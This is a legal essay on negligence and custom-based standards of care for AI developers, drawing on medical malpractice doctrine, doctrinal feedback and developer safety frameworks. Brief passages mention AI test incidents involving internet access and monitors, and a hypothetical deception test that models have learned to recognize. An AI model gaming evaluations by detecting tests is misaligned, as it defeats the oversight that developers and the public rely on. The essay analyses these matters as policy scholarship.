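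AISI and Irregular can defend giving the model internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may make a dangerous model look safe, and the public bears the risk when the developer releases it. Irregular makes this argument in the post-mortem that CyberScoop quotes. It's a good reason to allow some access, but not to leave the access unrestricted or the model unmonitored.

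Irregular's decision to cut off internet access could create the problem that Parchomovsky and Stein describe. If complete isolation becomes the custom, an evaluator that allows limited access under live monitoring will have to justify itself after any accident, even if its tests find dangers that isolated tests miss. A court should compare the total risk of each method, including the risk of releasing a model that nobody has tested realistically.

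Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff couldn't use the safety improvements a defendant made after the accidents as evidence of negligence. She could use them for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. The rule doesn't exclude measures that were already in place, so the monitors OpenAI was running on other work would be better evidence than the one Anthropic built in August.

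A jury could accept OpenAI's defense and find that it took reasonable care. Hugging Face would then bear the cost of an experiment it had no part in. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. The main alternative is strict liability, which American courts already apply to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. A company that damages a neighbor's house with explosives has to pay even if it was careful, and it can't defend itself by showing that other companies blast the same way.

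## Medical malpractice and the professions that set their own standard

For most of the twentieth century, American courts held that doctors, unlike blasting companies, had taken reasonable care if they had followed the custom of their profession, and juries could not find otherwise. If the same rule applied to AI developers, proof that they had run the industry's usual tests would end many lawsuits against them.

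### The doctors' privilege

Peters writes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that doctors were originally held to the same rule as everyone else and gained the power to set their own standard as their social status rose. He dates the change to the twentieth century in that paper, but to the late nineteenth in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (2002).

In a traditional malpractice trial, jurors decide only whether the doctor did what doctors customarily do. They do not weigh the value of a precaution themselves, because the profession has the privilege of settling how much care is enough.

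Courts gave two reasons for letting doctors set their own standard. One was that laypeople cannot judge medical methods. In *Pedigo v. Roseberry*, a 1937 case that Peters quotes, the Missouri Supreme Court did not want juries "turned loose" to condemn a treatment that the most skillful surgeons uniformly used. The other was that doctors could be trusted to put their patients' welfare ahead of their own income. Courts did not extend that trust to railroads or tug companies.

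A patient usually needs a medical expert to testify that the doctor fell below the standard, and without one the judge will dismiss the case. The main exception is a mistake anyone can recognize, such as leaving a sponge inside the patient. Even with an expert, the patient may lose if the profession is divided. In *Graham v. Alcoa Steamship* (1953), a federal appeals court approved the dismissal of a case in which the experts disagreed about the best treatment, because a lay jury would have had to settle a question that doctors could not. The underlying idea is the "two schools of thought" doctrine, under which a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession has met the standard of care.

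Experts often don't know how most doctors practice, and many patients are too unusual for any prevailing practice to exist. Therefore, Peters reports, courts in many states that officially judge doctors by custom let experts testify that the care was not "acceptable" or "appropriate", without asking how common that care was.

### From local to national custom

At first, courts compared a doctor only with others in the same or a similar place. This "locality rule" protected country doctors, who lacked the hospitals and colleagues of a big city. It also let the few doctors in a small town set a low standard for themselves, and an injured patient had to find one of them willing to testify against another. *Medical Malpractice* (Kaye and Appelbaum, 2025) explains that courts moved to national standards once technology, training and better communication had given doctors everywhere access to much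 the same knowledge.

A Jotwell review of an article by Anna Laakmann reports that a significant number of doctors began to follow national practices when their states adopted the national standard, apparently because the law had changed and not because they had reconsidered what was best for patients.

Location can still matter as a proxy for resources. Hall's *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026) notes that courts may consider the facilities and treatments available to a doctor. A rural clinic without a scanner isn't careless for failing to scan a patient, but it may be if it doesn't send the patient to a hospital that has one.

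A small AI company could make the rural clinic's argument that it should not have to match a frontier developer's testing budget. That would be a fair point about a modest product. But if the company has trained a model that might help someone make a weapon and can't afford to test for that itself, it can still withhold the model or pay someone else to test it.

### *Helling v. Carey*

In 1959 Barbara Helling began seeing two ophthalmologists in Washington State for nearsightedness, and they fitted her with contact lenses. Over the following years she complained of irritation, which they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968 one of them tested her eye pressure and found that she had glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had permanently lost her peripheral vision and much of her central vision.

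Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one person in 25,000 in that age group had glaucoma. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed in 1974. It described the test as simple, inexpensive and harmless, quoted *The T.J. Hooper*, and held that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law, leaving a second jury to decide only the damages. Peters calls it the most famous decision refusing to equate medical custom with reasonable care.

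The result looks right if one compares the price of a single test with the loss of a young woman's sight. But the doctors did not know which patient was ill, so a rule requiring the test would apply to all of their patients under 40. If a test costs $10 and one patient in 25,000 has the disease, finding one case costs

25,000 × $10 = $250,000

which may well be worth paying to prevent blindness. Glaucoma can begin at any age, though, so one test per patient is not enough. Ten annual tests would bring the cost to $2.5 million, and if 2 percent of healthy patients had a high reading, each round would send about 500 people for further examinations they didn't need. These costs are invented, and with other figures routine testing could still be worthwhile. The court did not attempt the calculation. It could also have ruled more narrowly that these doctors should have tested this patient, who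 kept returning with complaints about her eyes.

The same mistake is easy to make about AI. After an accident, the test that would have caught the problem looks easy to run, but beforehand it was one of perhaps thousands of easy tests for equally unlikely failures, and the developer could not have known which one it would need. A plaintiff has a much better argument if there were already signs of that particular failure.

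In 1975, the Washington legislature considered a bill that would have judged doctors by the care "practiced" by others in the profession. Legislators changed "practiced" to "possessed" before passing it. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another glaucoma case, the state's high court relied partly on that change to hold that *Helling* was still good law, since doctors may possess more skill than they ordinarily use.

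### *Bolam*, *Bolitho* and logical analysis

English judges have also deferred to doctors, but they look to professional opinion more than to how common a practice is. In 1954 John Bolam, a patient with depression, received electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. The convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants, which had risks of their own, and about whether restraint made fractures more or less likely.

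In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical men" accepts as proper, even if another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.

A responsible body can be small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the opinion of about eleven specialist spinal surgeons, out of more than a thousand surgeons in the wider field. That reasoning would be extremely generous to developers if applied to frontier AI. The safety staff of a single developer outnumber those surgeons, so a company might try to present its own employees as the responsible body that approves of its testing.

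The House of Lords set a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, who was two, was in the hospital with breathing difficulties. A nurse twice called a senior doctor, who did not come, and Patrick then suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have arranged for someone to see him. It argued that her absence made no difference because she would not have put a breathing tube down his throat, and that this decision would have been proper. Experts disagreed sharply about whether leaving the tube out would have been proper.

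Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge does not have to accept an opinion just because eminent doctors sincerely hold it. The opinion must withstand logical analysis, which means the experts must have compared the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject expert medical opinion only rarely. He did not reject the expert opinion in this case, because inserting a tube was itself risky and the boy had seemed well between attacks, so the family lost.

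A case about lawyers, which *Bolitho* cites, illustrates the limit better. Nearly all solicitors in Hong Kong completed property sales by handing over the buyer's money in return for the other solicitor's promise to send the documents. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), a solicitor took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, held that the practice was negligent because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid. Under Irish law, too, customary practice usually protects a professional, but not if the practice has obvious flaws and dangers, according to Legal Guide's *Professional Negligence I*.

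Professional status would therefore have given AI developers little protection in the 2026 accidents at Irregular. No expert could give a logical reason for failing to check whether the test machines were online. But an expert might well be able to justify allowing a model limited internet access under supervision, and *Bolam* would help a developer who had done that.

### Why American courts began to retreat

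Both traditional reasons for deference have weakened. Peters, who advised the drafters of the new *Restatement* on malpractice and supports its approach, reviews studies in which independent medical experts rated cases that had gone to trial. Doctors won about half of the jury trials that the reviewers thought the patient should have won, and 70 to 80 percent of the toss-ups. In weak cases, juries disagreed with the reviewers 10 to 20 percent of the time, while physician reviewers typically disagree with one another 25 to 30 percent of the time.

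These results are reassuring about juries in malpractice trials. Peters acknowledges that some of the pattern may come from which cases the parties settled, but he finds the same result across studies with different designs. He suggests that doctors win partly because they have better lawyers and experts, and partly because the public is suspicious of patients who sue. A large AI company would have the lawyers and experts but might not have the public's goodwill.

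There is also good evidence that money affects medical practice. Physicians who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order such services far more often than those who do not, and cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them more often than other doctors do. Custom can lag behind science. Fifteen years after a major study showed the value of strict glucose control, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. For decades, surgeons' confidence in radical mastectomy prevented the trials that would have shown it was unnecessary.

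University physicians have often told Peters that it was legally safer to follow common practice, even when research had discredited it. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and law professor, makes a related complaint in a Medical Economics interview, *The new standard for medical malpractice* (2025). Doctors like to follow the evidence, he says, but evidence changes, and the traditional test judges them by what most doctors do.

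### Counting the states

Peters counted 21 of 51 jurisdictions, or 41 percent, that had abandoned custom by 2000. Eleven states and the District of Columbia had expressly refused to treat it as conclusive, and another nine states had adopted a "reasonable physician" test without saying what role custom should play. He left out Pennsylvania, Ohio, California and Oklahoma, where some appeals courts had rejected custom but the law was unclear.

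The count depends on how one reads ambiguous sentences. Oregon's statute refers to the care "used by ordinarily careful physicians", which mixes what doctors do with what careful ones would do. Wisconsin is even harder to classify. Peters listed it in 2002 among the states that had rejected custom, citing a 1996 decision, but his later article quotes a 2017 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that customary care sets the standard and need not be scientifically tested or proven effective. In response to similar findings about other states on his list, Peters has said that their courts may use the language of custom but no longer treat custom as conclusive.

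Peters also cites a memorandum by Larry Stewart, which found that a majority of states now have model jury instructions with a "reasonably prudent physician" test or something close to it. Stewart is a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer with an interest in that finding, but anyone can check the wording of the instructions.

Satz and Vertinsky (2025) give custom a larger role in *Customary Corruption*, a *William and Mary Law Review* article for which they hand-coded decided cases and statutes. They found that some states had tried to move away from professional custom, but that in most states it still played a critical part in establishing doctors' liability, and in many cases a determinative one.

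The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If 21 jurisdictions had abandoned custom by 2000, the other 30, a majority, had not. The remaining disagreement is about what has happened since and what happens at trial. Peters thinks many courts ignore the custom rule even where they recite it. But custom can also decide a case where the rule has been abandoned, if the judge tells jurors to ask what a reasonable physician would have done and every expert answers by describing what physicians usually do.

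### What the 2024 *Restatement* changed

Members of the American Law Institute approved its first *Restatement* devoted to medical malpractice in May 2024. The Institute had not published the final text when Hall wrote in February 2026, but its *Torts* (2024) says the approved drafts are its official position until publication. Section 5 measures a doctor's care by what similar providers would have "regarded as competent" in a similar situation.

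The definition bases the standard on what doctors consider competent instead of what they do. In the survey of internists by Graber and colleagues, the traditional test would be what the internists would have done, while the test under section 5 would be how they rated the defendant's care. The results can differ because doctors may know that they and their colleagues skip steps they should take. A comment on section 5 accordingly provides that a provider cannot defend deficient care merely by showing that many others give the same care.

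The drafters argued over how much weight to leave to custom. An early version of the comments said that custom "presumptively" establishes the standard of care. Peters had expected doctors' lawyers to object that the draft gave up too much of the old rule, but the opposition came from the patients' side, which thought the draft gave custom too much weight. The drafters removed the presumption. The compromise, which the Institute's council accepted in January 2024, still describes prevailing practices as "usually" competent, but an illustration shows that a patient can challenge an obsolete practice.

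Commentators describe the result in different ways. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), which Aaron wrote with three colleagues for the medical journal *JAMA*, presents it as a shift toward a more patient-centered idea of reasonable care. UNLV's casebook supplement *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* calls section 5 a "reasonable physician" standard. Peters says the drafters deliberately avoided that phrase, and he suspects they feared it would let jurors invent their own medical norms.

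Hall, one of the three drafters, reads section 5 as still letting the profession set the standard. He quotes a companion project's comment about professionals in general: if they agree on how to meet the standard of care, the jury "may not second-guess that determination." Stewart and another plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Peck, argue that Hand's rule in *The T.J. Hooper* should apply to doctors too.

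Hall's reading fits the text better. Section 5 lets a jury reject a common practice if an expert testifies that competent doctors regard it as substandard, but not just because the jurors themselves consider it careless. The difference matters in a case like *Helling*, where both sides' experts agreed that the profession did not require the test.

| Rule | What Helling would have to prove | Likely result |
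|---|---|---|
| Medical custom | Eye doctors customarily tested patients under 40 | She loses |
| *Bolam* | No responsible body of doctors approved of omitting the test | She loses |
| *Bolitho* | The same, or that the reasons for omitting it were illogical | She probably loses, since the disease was so rare |
| Section 5 | Eye doctors regarded omitting it as incompetent | She probably loses |
| Ordinary negligence | A prudent person would have tested her | The jury could go either way |

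Section 6 of the *Restatement* adds a rule about written guidelines, which Hall illustrates with breast cancer screening. A federal task force recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk, while the American Cancer Society recommends one every year. In Hall's example, a doctor follows the task force, and a patient is found to have advanced cancer 20 months after her last mammogram. The doctor can get the case to a jury by relying on the task force's guideline, even without an expert on the standard of care, but the patient loses before trial if she has only the Cancer Society's guideline and no expert.

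Hall defends the difference by arguing that several approaches may be acceptable. Following one of them shows that a doctor was competent, but departing from one does not show incompetence, because the doctor may have followed another. This reverses the usual position in negligence law, where departing from a custom tends to hurt a defendant more than complying with it helps.

The guideline has to be authoritative, and even then it is not conclusive. The task force bars members with substantial conflicts of interest and reviews the published evidence. Hall cites a case in which a federal court refused to rely on a different set of guidelines because the organizations behind them had moved from disinterested science to protecting their own members in litigation. A testing guideline that AI developers wrote for themselves would be open to the same objection.

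### When a company can shape the custom

Satz and Vertinsky are mainly concerned that drug companies help create the customs that later protect the doctors who prescribe their drugs. What doctors prescribe depends on their education, scientific studies and government regulation, and the companies influence all three to sell more drugs. If a patient is then harmed, the doctor can argue in defense that other doctors prescribe the drug the same way.

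Doctors often prescribe drugs for purposes that regulators have not approved, a practice called off-label prescribing. Peters reports that one prescription in five is off-label and that most such uses have no supporting research. Some off-label uses help patients, but others, such as the diet drug combination fen-phen, have caused devastating injuries. Peters also doubts the evidence for many other clinical routines, and critics have long doubted the evidence for electronic fetal monitoring.

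Satz and Vertinsky would abandon the custom rule for prescribing and make custom only one factor in deciding whether a doctor acted reasonably. That remedy seems proportionate, since jurors could still consider what doctors do, and a patient could show where the custom came from.

AI developers can get the same defense more directly. A drug company has to persuade hundreds of thousands of doctors who don't work for it, and some of them will resist. A frontier developer employs the people who design its tests, sets their budget and decides when the testing stops. If four or five such companies settle on a weak test, they have set the custom themselves.

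### Is AI development a profession?

Choi thinks medicine may nevertheless be a useful model. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argues that courts should concentrate on the conduct of the people who build AI systems, and that a customary standard of care "arguably" suits them better than a reasonableness standard. AI practices are changing quickly and differ between uses, so he doubts that courts could distill a single standard of reasonable development. Decades of attempts to define "reasonable" software development have left the field divided into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. If courts deferred to custom, several schools of thought could flourish until the evidence improved.

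Choi does not intend this to give developers immunity. Experts would have to testify in court about the industry's customs, which would make those customs public. A plaintiff could still win if a developer did something that every school considered unacceptable. Choi suggests compiling lists of such practices, as organizations have begun to do in cybersecurity.

AI developers can be compared with doctors on four features of an established profession: licensing, discipline, a duty to clients and a settled body of knowledge.

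Nobody needs a license to train a model. Choi says many commentators consider licensing essential to a profession, but he isn't sure they are right. He sees some value in licensing because it could keep out careless or malicious amateurs, though he also thinks a country that required it might lose ground to countries that don't restrict the work.

AI researchers also face no professional discipline. A medical board can revoke a doctor's license, which bars him from practicing in that state for any employer. An AI researcher who approves a reckless release may be fired, but no board can stop a rival company from hiring her. This matters more than the lack of an entrance exam, because the power to expel members lets a profession enforce its norms against those who profit from ignoring them.

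A doctor owes professional duties to a particular patient. In *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, Hall explains that professional standards apply once a doctor undertakes a patient's care, and that ordinary negligence law governs before then. An AI engineer works for an employer and often never meets the model's users, let alone the people those users harm. A consultant who builds a system for one hospital and advises it on the risks comes much closer to having a client. Some scholars would impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies that hold people's data, but Choi doubts that it would change how engineers work.

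The case for a settled body of knowledge is stronger. As Choi notes, commercial AI systems all rely on data-driven machine learning, the most capable ones use a narrow range of designs, and relatively few people can build them. But knowing how to build a model is different from knowing how to establish that it is safe. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which Choi cites, acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risks. Developers broadly agree on which dangers to test for, but they use their own scales and thresholds, so they could not easily tell a court what counts as a competent result.

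AI development therefore lacks licensing and professional discipline, rarely involves a relationship like that between doctor and patient, and has only part of the knowledge a profession needs. Courts have been skeptical before of treating computer work as a profession. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a business that had bought a disappointing computer system asked a federal court in New Jersey to recognize "computer malpractice". The judge declined, reasoning that work does not carry a professional's greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business.

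### Volkswagen's engineers

The best reply to Choi is *Rossel v. Volkswagen of America*, decided in 1985, almost forty years before his essay. Volkswagen had placed a car's battery inside the passenger compartment, and after a crash, acid from the broken battery burned a baby. The company wanted the court to judge its design by the standards of automotive engineers, who have degrees, technical literature and specialized knowledge that jurors lack. As Peters recounts, the Arizona Supreme Court refused to let engineers set their own standard as doctors do. The court deferred to doctors because it trusted them to set standards mainly to protect the public, not to increase profits.

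A frontier developer is much more like Volkswagen than like a family doctor. It sells a product on a large scale, competes to release it first, and saves money if it tests less. Individual researchers may care a great deal about safety, as many car engineers do, but the company decides what to ship. Modern medicine is also a business, as Peters argues, but that is a reason to trust doctors less rather than to extend their privilege to another industry.

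Choi is right that jurors should not have to pick the one correct way to develop AI. Ordinary negligence law doesn't require them to, since two developers can use different methods and both be reasonable. A developer can call experts to explain why its approach was sound, and the jury may well believe them. But under the ordinary rule, the developer can't win merely by proving that its approach was common.

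Deference would also work badly with so few companies. The two schools of thought doctrine makes sense when thousands of doctors have independently chosen between treatments. If five developers test in five different ways, each could claim to be its own school, and a plaintiff could hardly prove that any had departed from custom. If all five test the same way, the plaintiff has no better practice to point to.

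Developers might not want the bargain. Choi notes that courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial losses, but that this restriction does not apply to professional malpractice. If developers were treated as professionals, a business that lost money because a model gave it bad advice could have a claim against them that it would not have against an ordinary manufacturer. Individual developers would probably also need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when Choi wrote and which insurers would have to price by trial and error.

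## How legal reliance on custom changes what developers test

A developer that expects a court to compare its testing with that of its peers may add a test to look careful, or drop one that no rival runs. Either decision changes the custom that a jury will hear about in the next case. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, calls this process "doctrinal feedback" and argues that it has made American medicine more wasteful.

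### How practice becomes the next standard

Gibson imagines a doctor who is nearly certain that a patient's swollen lymph node is only infected. A jury might blame her if it turned out to be cancer, so she orders an ultrasound she considers unnecessary. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes customary, and omitting it starts to look like malpractice. A doctor who wants a margin of safety against liability now has to order something more, perhaps a biopsy.

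Feedback occurs only if the legal standard depends on what people actually do and people regularly do more or less than it requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour stays at 55 even if everyone drives 70. But if the limit were reset each day to the previous day's average speed, it would keep rising as long as drivers went slightly over it.

Suppose reasonable care starts out as 100 hours of testing per model, and courts then require whatever developers did last time. If every developer exceeds the standard by 10 percent each round, it rises to 110 hours, then 121, and reaches about 195 after seven rounds. If every developer falls short by 10 percent, it drops to 90 hours, then 81, and reaches about 48 after seven rounds. In both cases the standard changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

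Ordinary negligence law should dampen this effect, because under *The T.J. Hooper* custom is only evidence. Say courts give half the weight to custom and half to their own estimate that 100 hours is right:

new standard = ½ × 100 + ½ × current practice

If developers always exceed the standard by 10 percent, it rises to 105 hours, then to almost 108, and levels off at about 111. If they always fall short by 10 percent, it levels off at about 91. The standard levels off only if the court has its own estimate. Judges who lack the numbers for Hand's formula tend to rely on custom instead, so in AI cases custom may carry far more than half the weight.

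### Why people overshoot or undershoot

Gibson explains why people miss the standard by relying on a 1984 study by John Calfee and Richard Craswell of how people respond to uncertain legal rules. People take too little care when that saves them a lot and they would probably escape liability anyway. They take too much when extra care requires little of them and a court might mistakenly hold even a careful person liable.

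The same developer can produce both results. Suppose it is choosing between 90, 100 and 110 hours of testing, at $10,000 an hour. There is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage and, for simplicity, the number of hours does not affect that chance.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of losing if sued | Total expected cost if victims always sue | Total expected cost if victims sue one time in ten |
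|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 hours | $900,000 | 70% | $1.6 million | $970,000 |
| 100 hours | $1 million | 50% | $1.5 million | $1.05 million |
| 110 hours | $1.1 million | 20% | $1.3 million | $1.12 million |

If victims always sue, the developer does best with 110 hours, because the last ten hours cost $100,000 and save $300,000 in expected damages. If most victims never find out which model harmed them, it does best with 90 hours. Gibson adds that people tend to take more care if they are risk-averse or overestimate the odds of a lawsuit.

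Vague law is a problem for Epstein's defense of custom. People most need custom as a guide when the law is vague, but vagueness also leads them to take too much or too little care. A court that defers to the resulting custom then adopts their error.

### Fetal monitors

Gibson's main evidence comes from obstetrics. Doctors use electronic fetal monitors to record a fetus's heart rate continuously during labor, hoping to detect a lack of oxygen before it damages the brain. The older method is to listen at intervals with a stethoscope.

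Hospitals began using electronic fetal monitors around 1970, before anyone had rigorously tested them. Doctors were so sure of the benefits that they thought it unethical to deny monitoring to a control group. The researcher who ran the first randomized trial, in 1976, wanted results that would persuade reluctant mothers and was surprised to find no benefit. Later trials had mostly similar results. Monitoring reduced seizures in newborns, though these seizures seemed to do no lasting harm. It prevented no more deaths or lasting injuries than listening to the heartbeat at intervals, and it led to more cesareans. One study estimated that doctors would perform 2,324 unnecessary interventions for each one that might prevent cerebral palsy.

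Doctors nevertheless used the monitors in 43 percent of American births in 1980, 62 percent in 1988 and 85 percent in 2002. Lawsuits probably contributed to the increase. An Oklahoma jury made what was then the state's largest malpractice award against a doctor who had not used a monitor at a birth in 1978. Some doctors who accepted the research and publicly supported using the stethoscope admitted they would keep using monitors themselves. A committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that fear of liability was at least partly responsible.

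This evidence better explains why the practice survived than how it began. Early adopters expected to save lives, manufacturers promoted the machines, and *Life* magazine ran photographs of a healthy baby whose distress a monitor had detected. Gibson also found only one complete cycle. Newer devices that would add another layer of monitoring existed by 2008, but they had not spread.

AI developers could get stuck in the same way. Suppose all five of the invented companies run a deception test that their newest models have learned to recognize. If one company drops the test, a future plaintiff could easily ask why it stopped when the other four did not, so its lawyers may advise keeping it. Its researchers would then spend time on a test that no longer measures much, instead of building a better one.

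### When states changed the standard

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, tested whether doctors respond to a change in the custom that courts apply. States had replaced local standards of care with national ones at different times. He measured the gap between state and national rates of use for various treatments and diagnostic procedures, before and after each state changed its rule. The gap shrank by 30 to 50 percent after the change.

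If doctors performed a procedure on 20 of every 100 patients nationally and 30 of every 100 in one state, that state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27 per 100. In a state that started at 10, the rate would rise to between 13 and 15.

The staggered timing makes the legal explanation more convincing, because better communication might also have brought doctors' habits together, but it would have affected states that kept the old rule too. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that county surgery rates also moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties, where one would expect the largest effect because the old rule had mainly protected rural doctors.

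Most research on malpractice reform has studied changes such as caps on damages, which affect what a mistake costs but not the standard of care. Frakes and Jena suggest that this is why researchers have usually found small effects on medical practice.

Frakes's results show doctors following a custom rather than a standard that keeps rising. In an article for the University of Chicago's law review, Frakes argues that courts adopt customs that money and other influences have already made excessive. On that view, the excess could have begun without fear of lawsuits. Gibson accepts that other motives can contribute to the process, but the difference between the two accounts matters for AI because developers have a financial reason to test less. A doctor usually earns a fee from an insurer for an extra test, while a developer pays for its own tests and may lose weeks of sales while it runs them.

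### Which way AI testing is likely to drift

Convergence could do harm even if the average amount of testing stayed the same. Suppose the five companies test each model for 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 hours. If each moves 40 percent of the way toward the average, they will test for 76, 88, 100, 112 and 124 hours. The company that tested least adds 16 hours, but the one that tested most drops 16, and those may have included a test that nobody else had thought of.

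AI developers have several reasons to test too little. Testing delays a release while competitors move ahead. Many victims will be strangers who never learn that a model was involved, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer can pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That fits the prediction, although competition could explain it even if the law had no effect.

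Developers also have reasons to run more tests than they need. A jury might award an enormous sum, and a developer that skipped a customary test would have to explain why. An automated benchmark costs little to add and looks good in a system card.

Developers will most likely do too much cheap testing and too little expensive testing. They would keep adding benchmarks and paperwork while cutting controlled trials with human participants, long examinations by outside specialists, and anything else that could delay a release. The total hours spent on testing might even rise. This prediction follows from Calfee and Craswell's conditions, but nobody has yet measured the effect in AI.

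The process also depends on what courts hear about a practice, which may differ from the practice itself. The experts in *Helling v. Carey* may have misdescribed their own profession. Gibson cites a later study that found a high percentage of eye doctors had been giving younger patients the glaucoma test. With AI, courts could easily hear an overstated account of the custom, because developers publicize their most impressive tests. A court that took those tests as typical would set a standard above the real custom.

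### Promises that depend on competitors

Some developers have written comparisons with competitors into their safety frameworks. These clauses mostly concern safeguards, but they also affect how much a developer tests, since it has less reason to look for a danger it no longer intends to guard against.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI (2026) wrote on May 28 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause was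 probably still in force then.

Anthropic had a similar clause and has since removed it. In a footnote to the May 14, 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that if another company reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." The company promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

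That reasoning is weakest when every developer uses it. If five developers each add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can call its own share small, but together they add about 5 points. OpenAI's condition about overall risk has the same weakness if the company measures only the risk its own adjustment adds.

Anthropic removed the footnote when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, but the rewrite did not make the policy stricter. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

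An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

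The list omits what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the list doesn't cover. This is weaker than a promise to pause, and a plaintiff would find it hard to prove that the company hadn't strongly considered doing so.

The promise to copy better safeguards could push standards up, since one company's improvement would spread to another without a lawsuit. But other companies could treat the rewrite as permission to promise less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises that concern, though it prefers honesty about a company's limits to commitments the company would not keep.

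### The cost of finding out

Liability can also discourage a developer from testing what its model can do. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that a test can produce evidence that may help a future plaintiff prove the model caused her injury. The evidence may also prove that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

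Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can often require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan considers the regulation of AI development far too weak to do this. He finds the problem especially disturbing because most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, so the public depends on them to discover the risks.

Suppose a developer suspects that a free test would show a 1 percent chance of a $100 million accident. It could fix the problem for $600,000, which would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Its expected costs might be:

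no test: 0.01 × 50% × $100 million = $500,000

test, but release unchanged: 0.01 × 80% × $300 million = $2.4 million

test and fix: $600,000 + 0.002 × 20% × $100 million = $640,000

The percentages in the middle are the chances that a jury finds the developer liable, and the $300 million includes punitive damages. Fixing the problem is worthwhile because it prevents $800,000 of expected harm, but the developer saves $140,000 by never running the test.

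The best reply is that ignorance can itself be negligent. If most rivals run the test, juries might hold a developer that skipped it liable 90 percent of the time. Skipping the test would then have an expected cost of $900,000, more than the cost of testing and fixing. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore strongest when nobody else runs a test, and custom can weaken that incentive only after other developers have adopted it.

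Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company can present its testing as proof of care. He also thinks negligence law gives a company's lawyers a useful argument to make to management, that matching or exceeding best practice offers some protection in court. Developers do publish some findings that hurt them, as Anthropic did after the 2026 break-ins, but companies that keep quiet can't be counted because they leave no public record.

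Strict liability would remove the advantage of looking careful but uninformed, since the developer would have to pay damages either way. Ramakrishnan doubts that it would solve the problem. Punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew, and collecting evidence of causation would become even riskier. A developer might also prefer to release a model for anyone to download, because victims would then find it harder to prove which model a criminal had used. Negligence law at least lets a jury punish that choice as careless.

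Neither rule works well for the largest disasters. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1 percent. He thinks a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both stronger programs.

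His figures support that claim only for the advanced program. The developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so its expected damages under the basic program are at most 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million. It might spend another $40 million on the advanced program to avoid them, but not another $190 million on the comprehensive program, even though that would prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm.

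Ramakrishnan suggests that when a developer has wrongfully injured someone, legislatures could add penalties if it failed to look for such harms and disclose them, or if it had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could add a further penalty if the developer had omitted a precaution that even one comparable company used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. This last penalty would reward the first company to adopt a good test by pressuring its rivals. It could also spread a bad test as quickly as obstetricians spread fetal monitors, unless courts closely examined whether the test would have made a difference.

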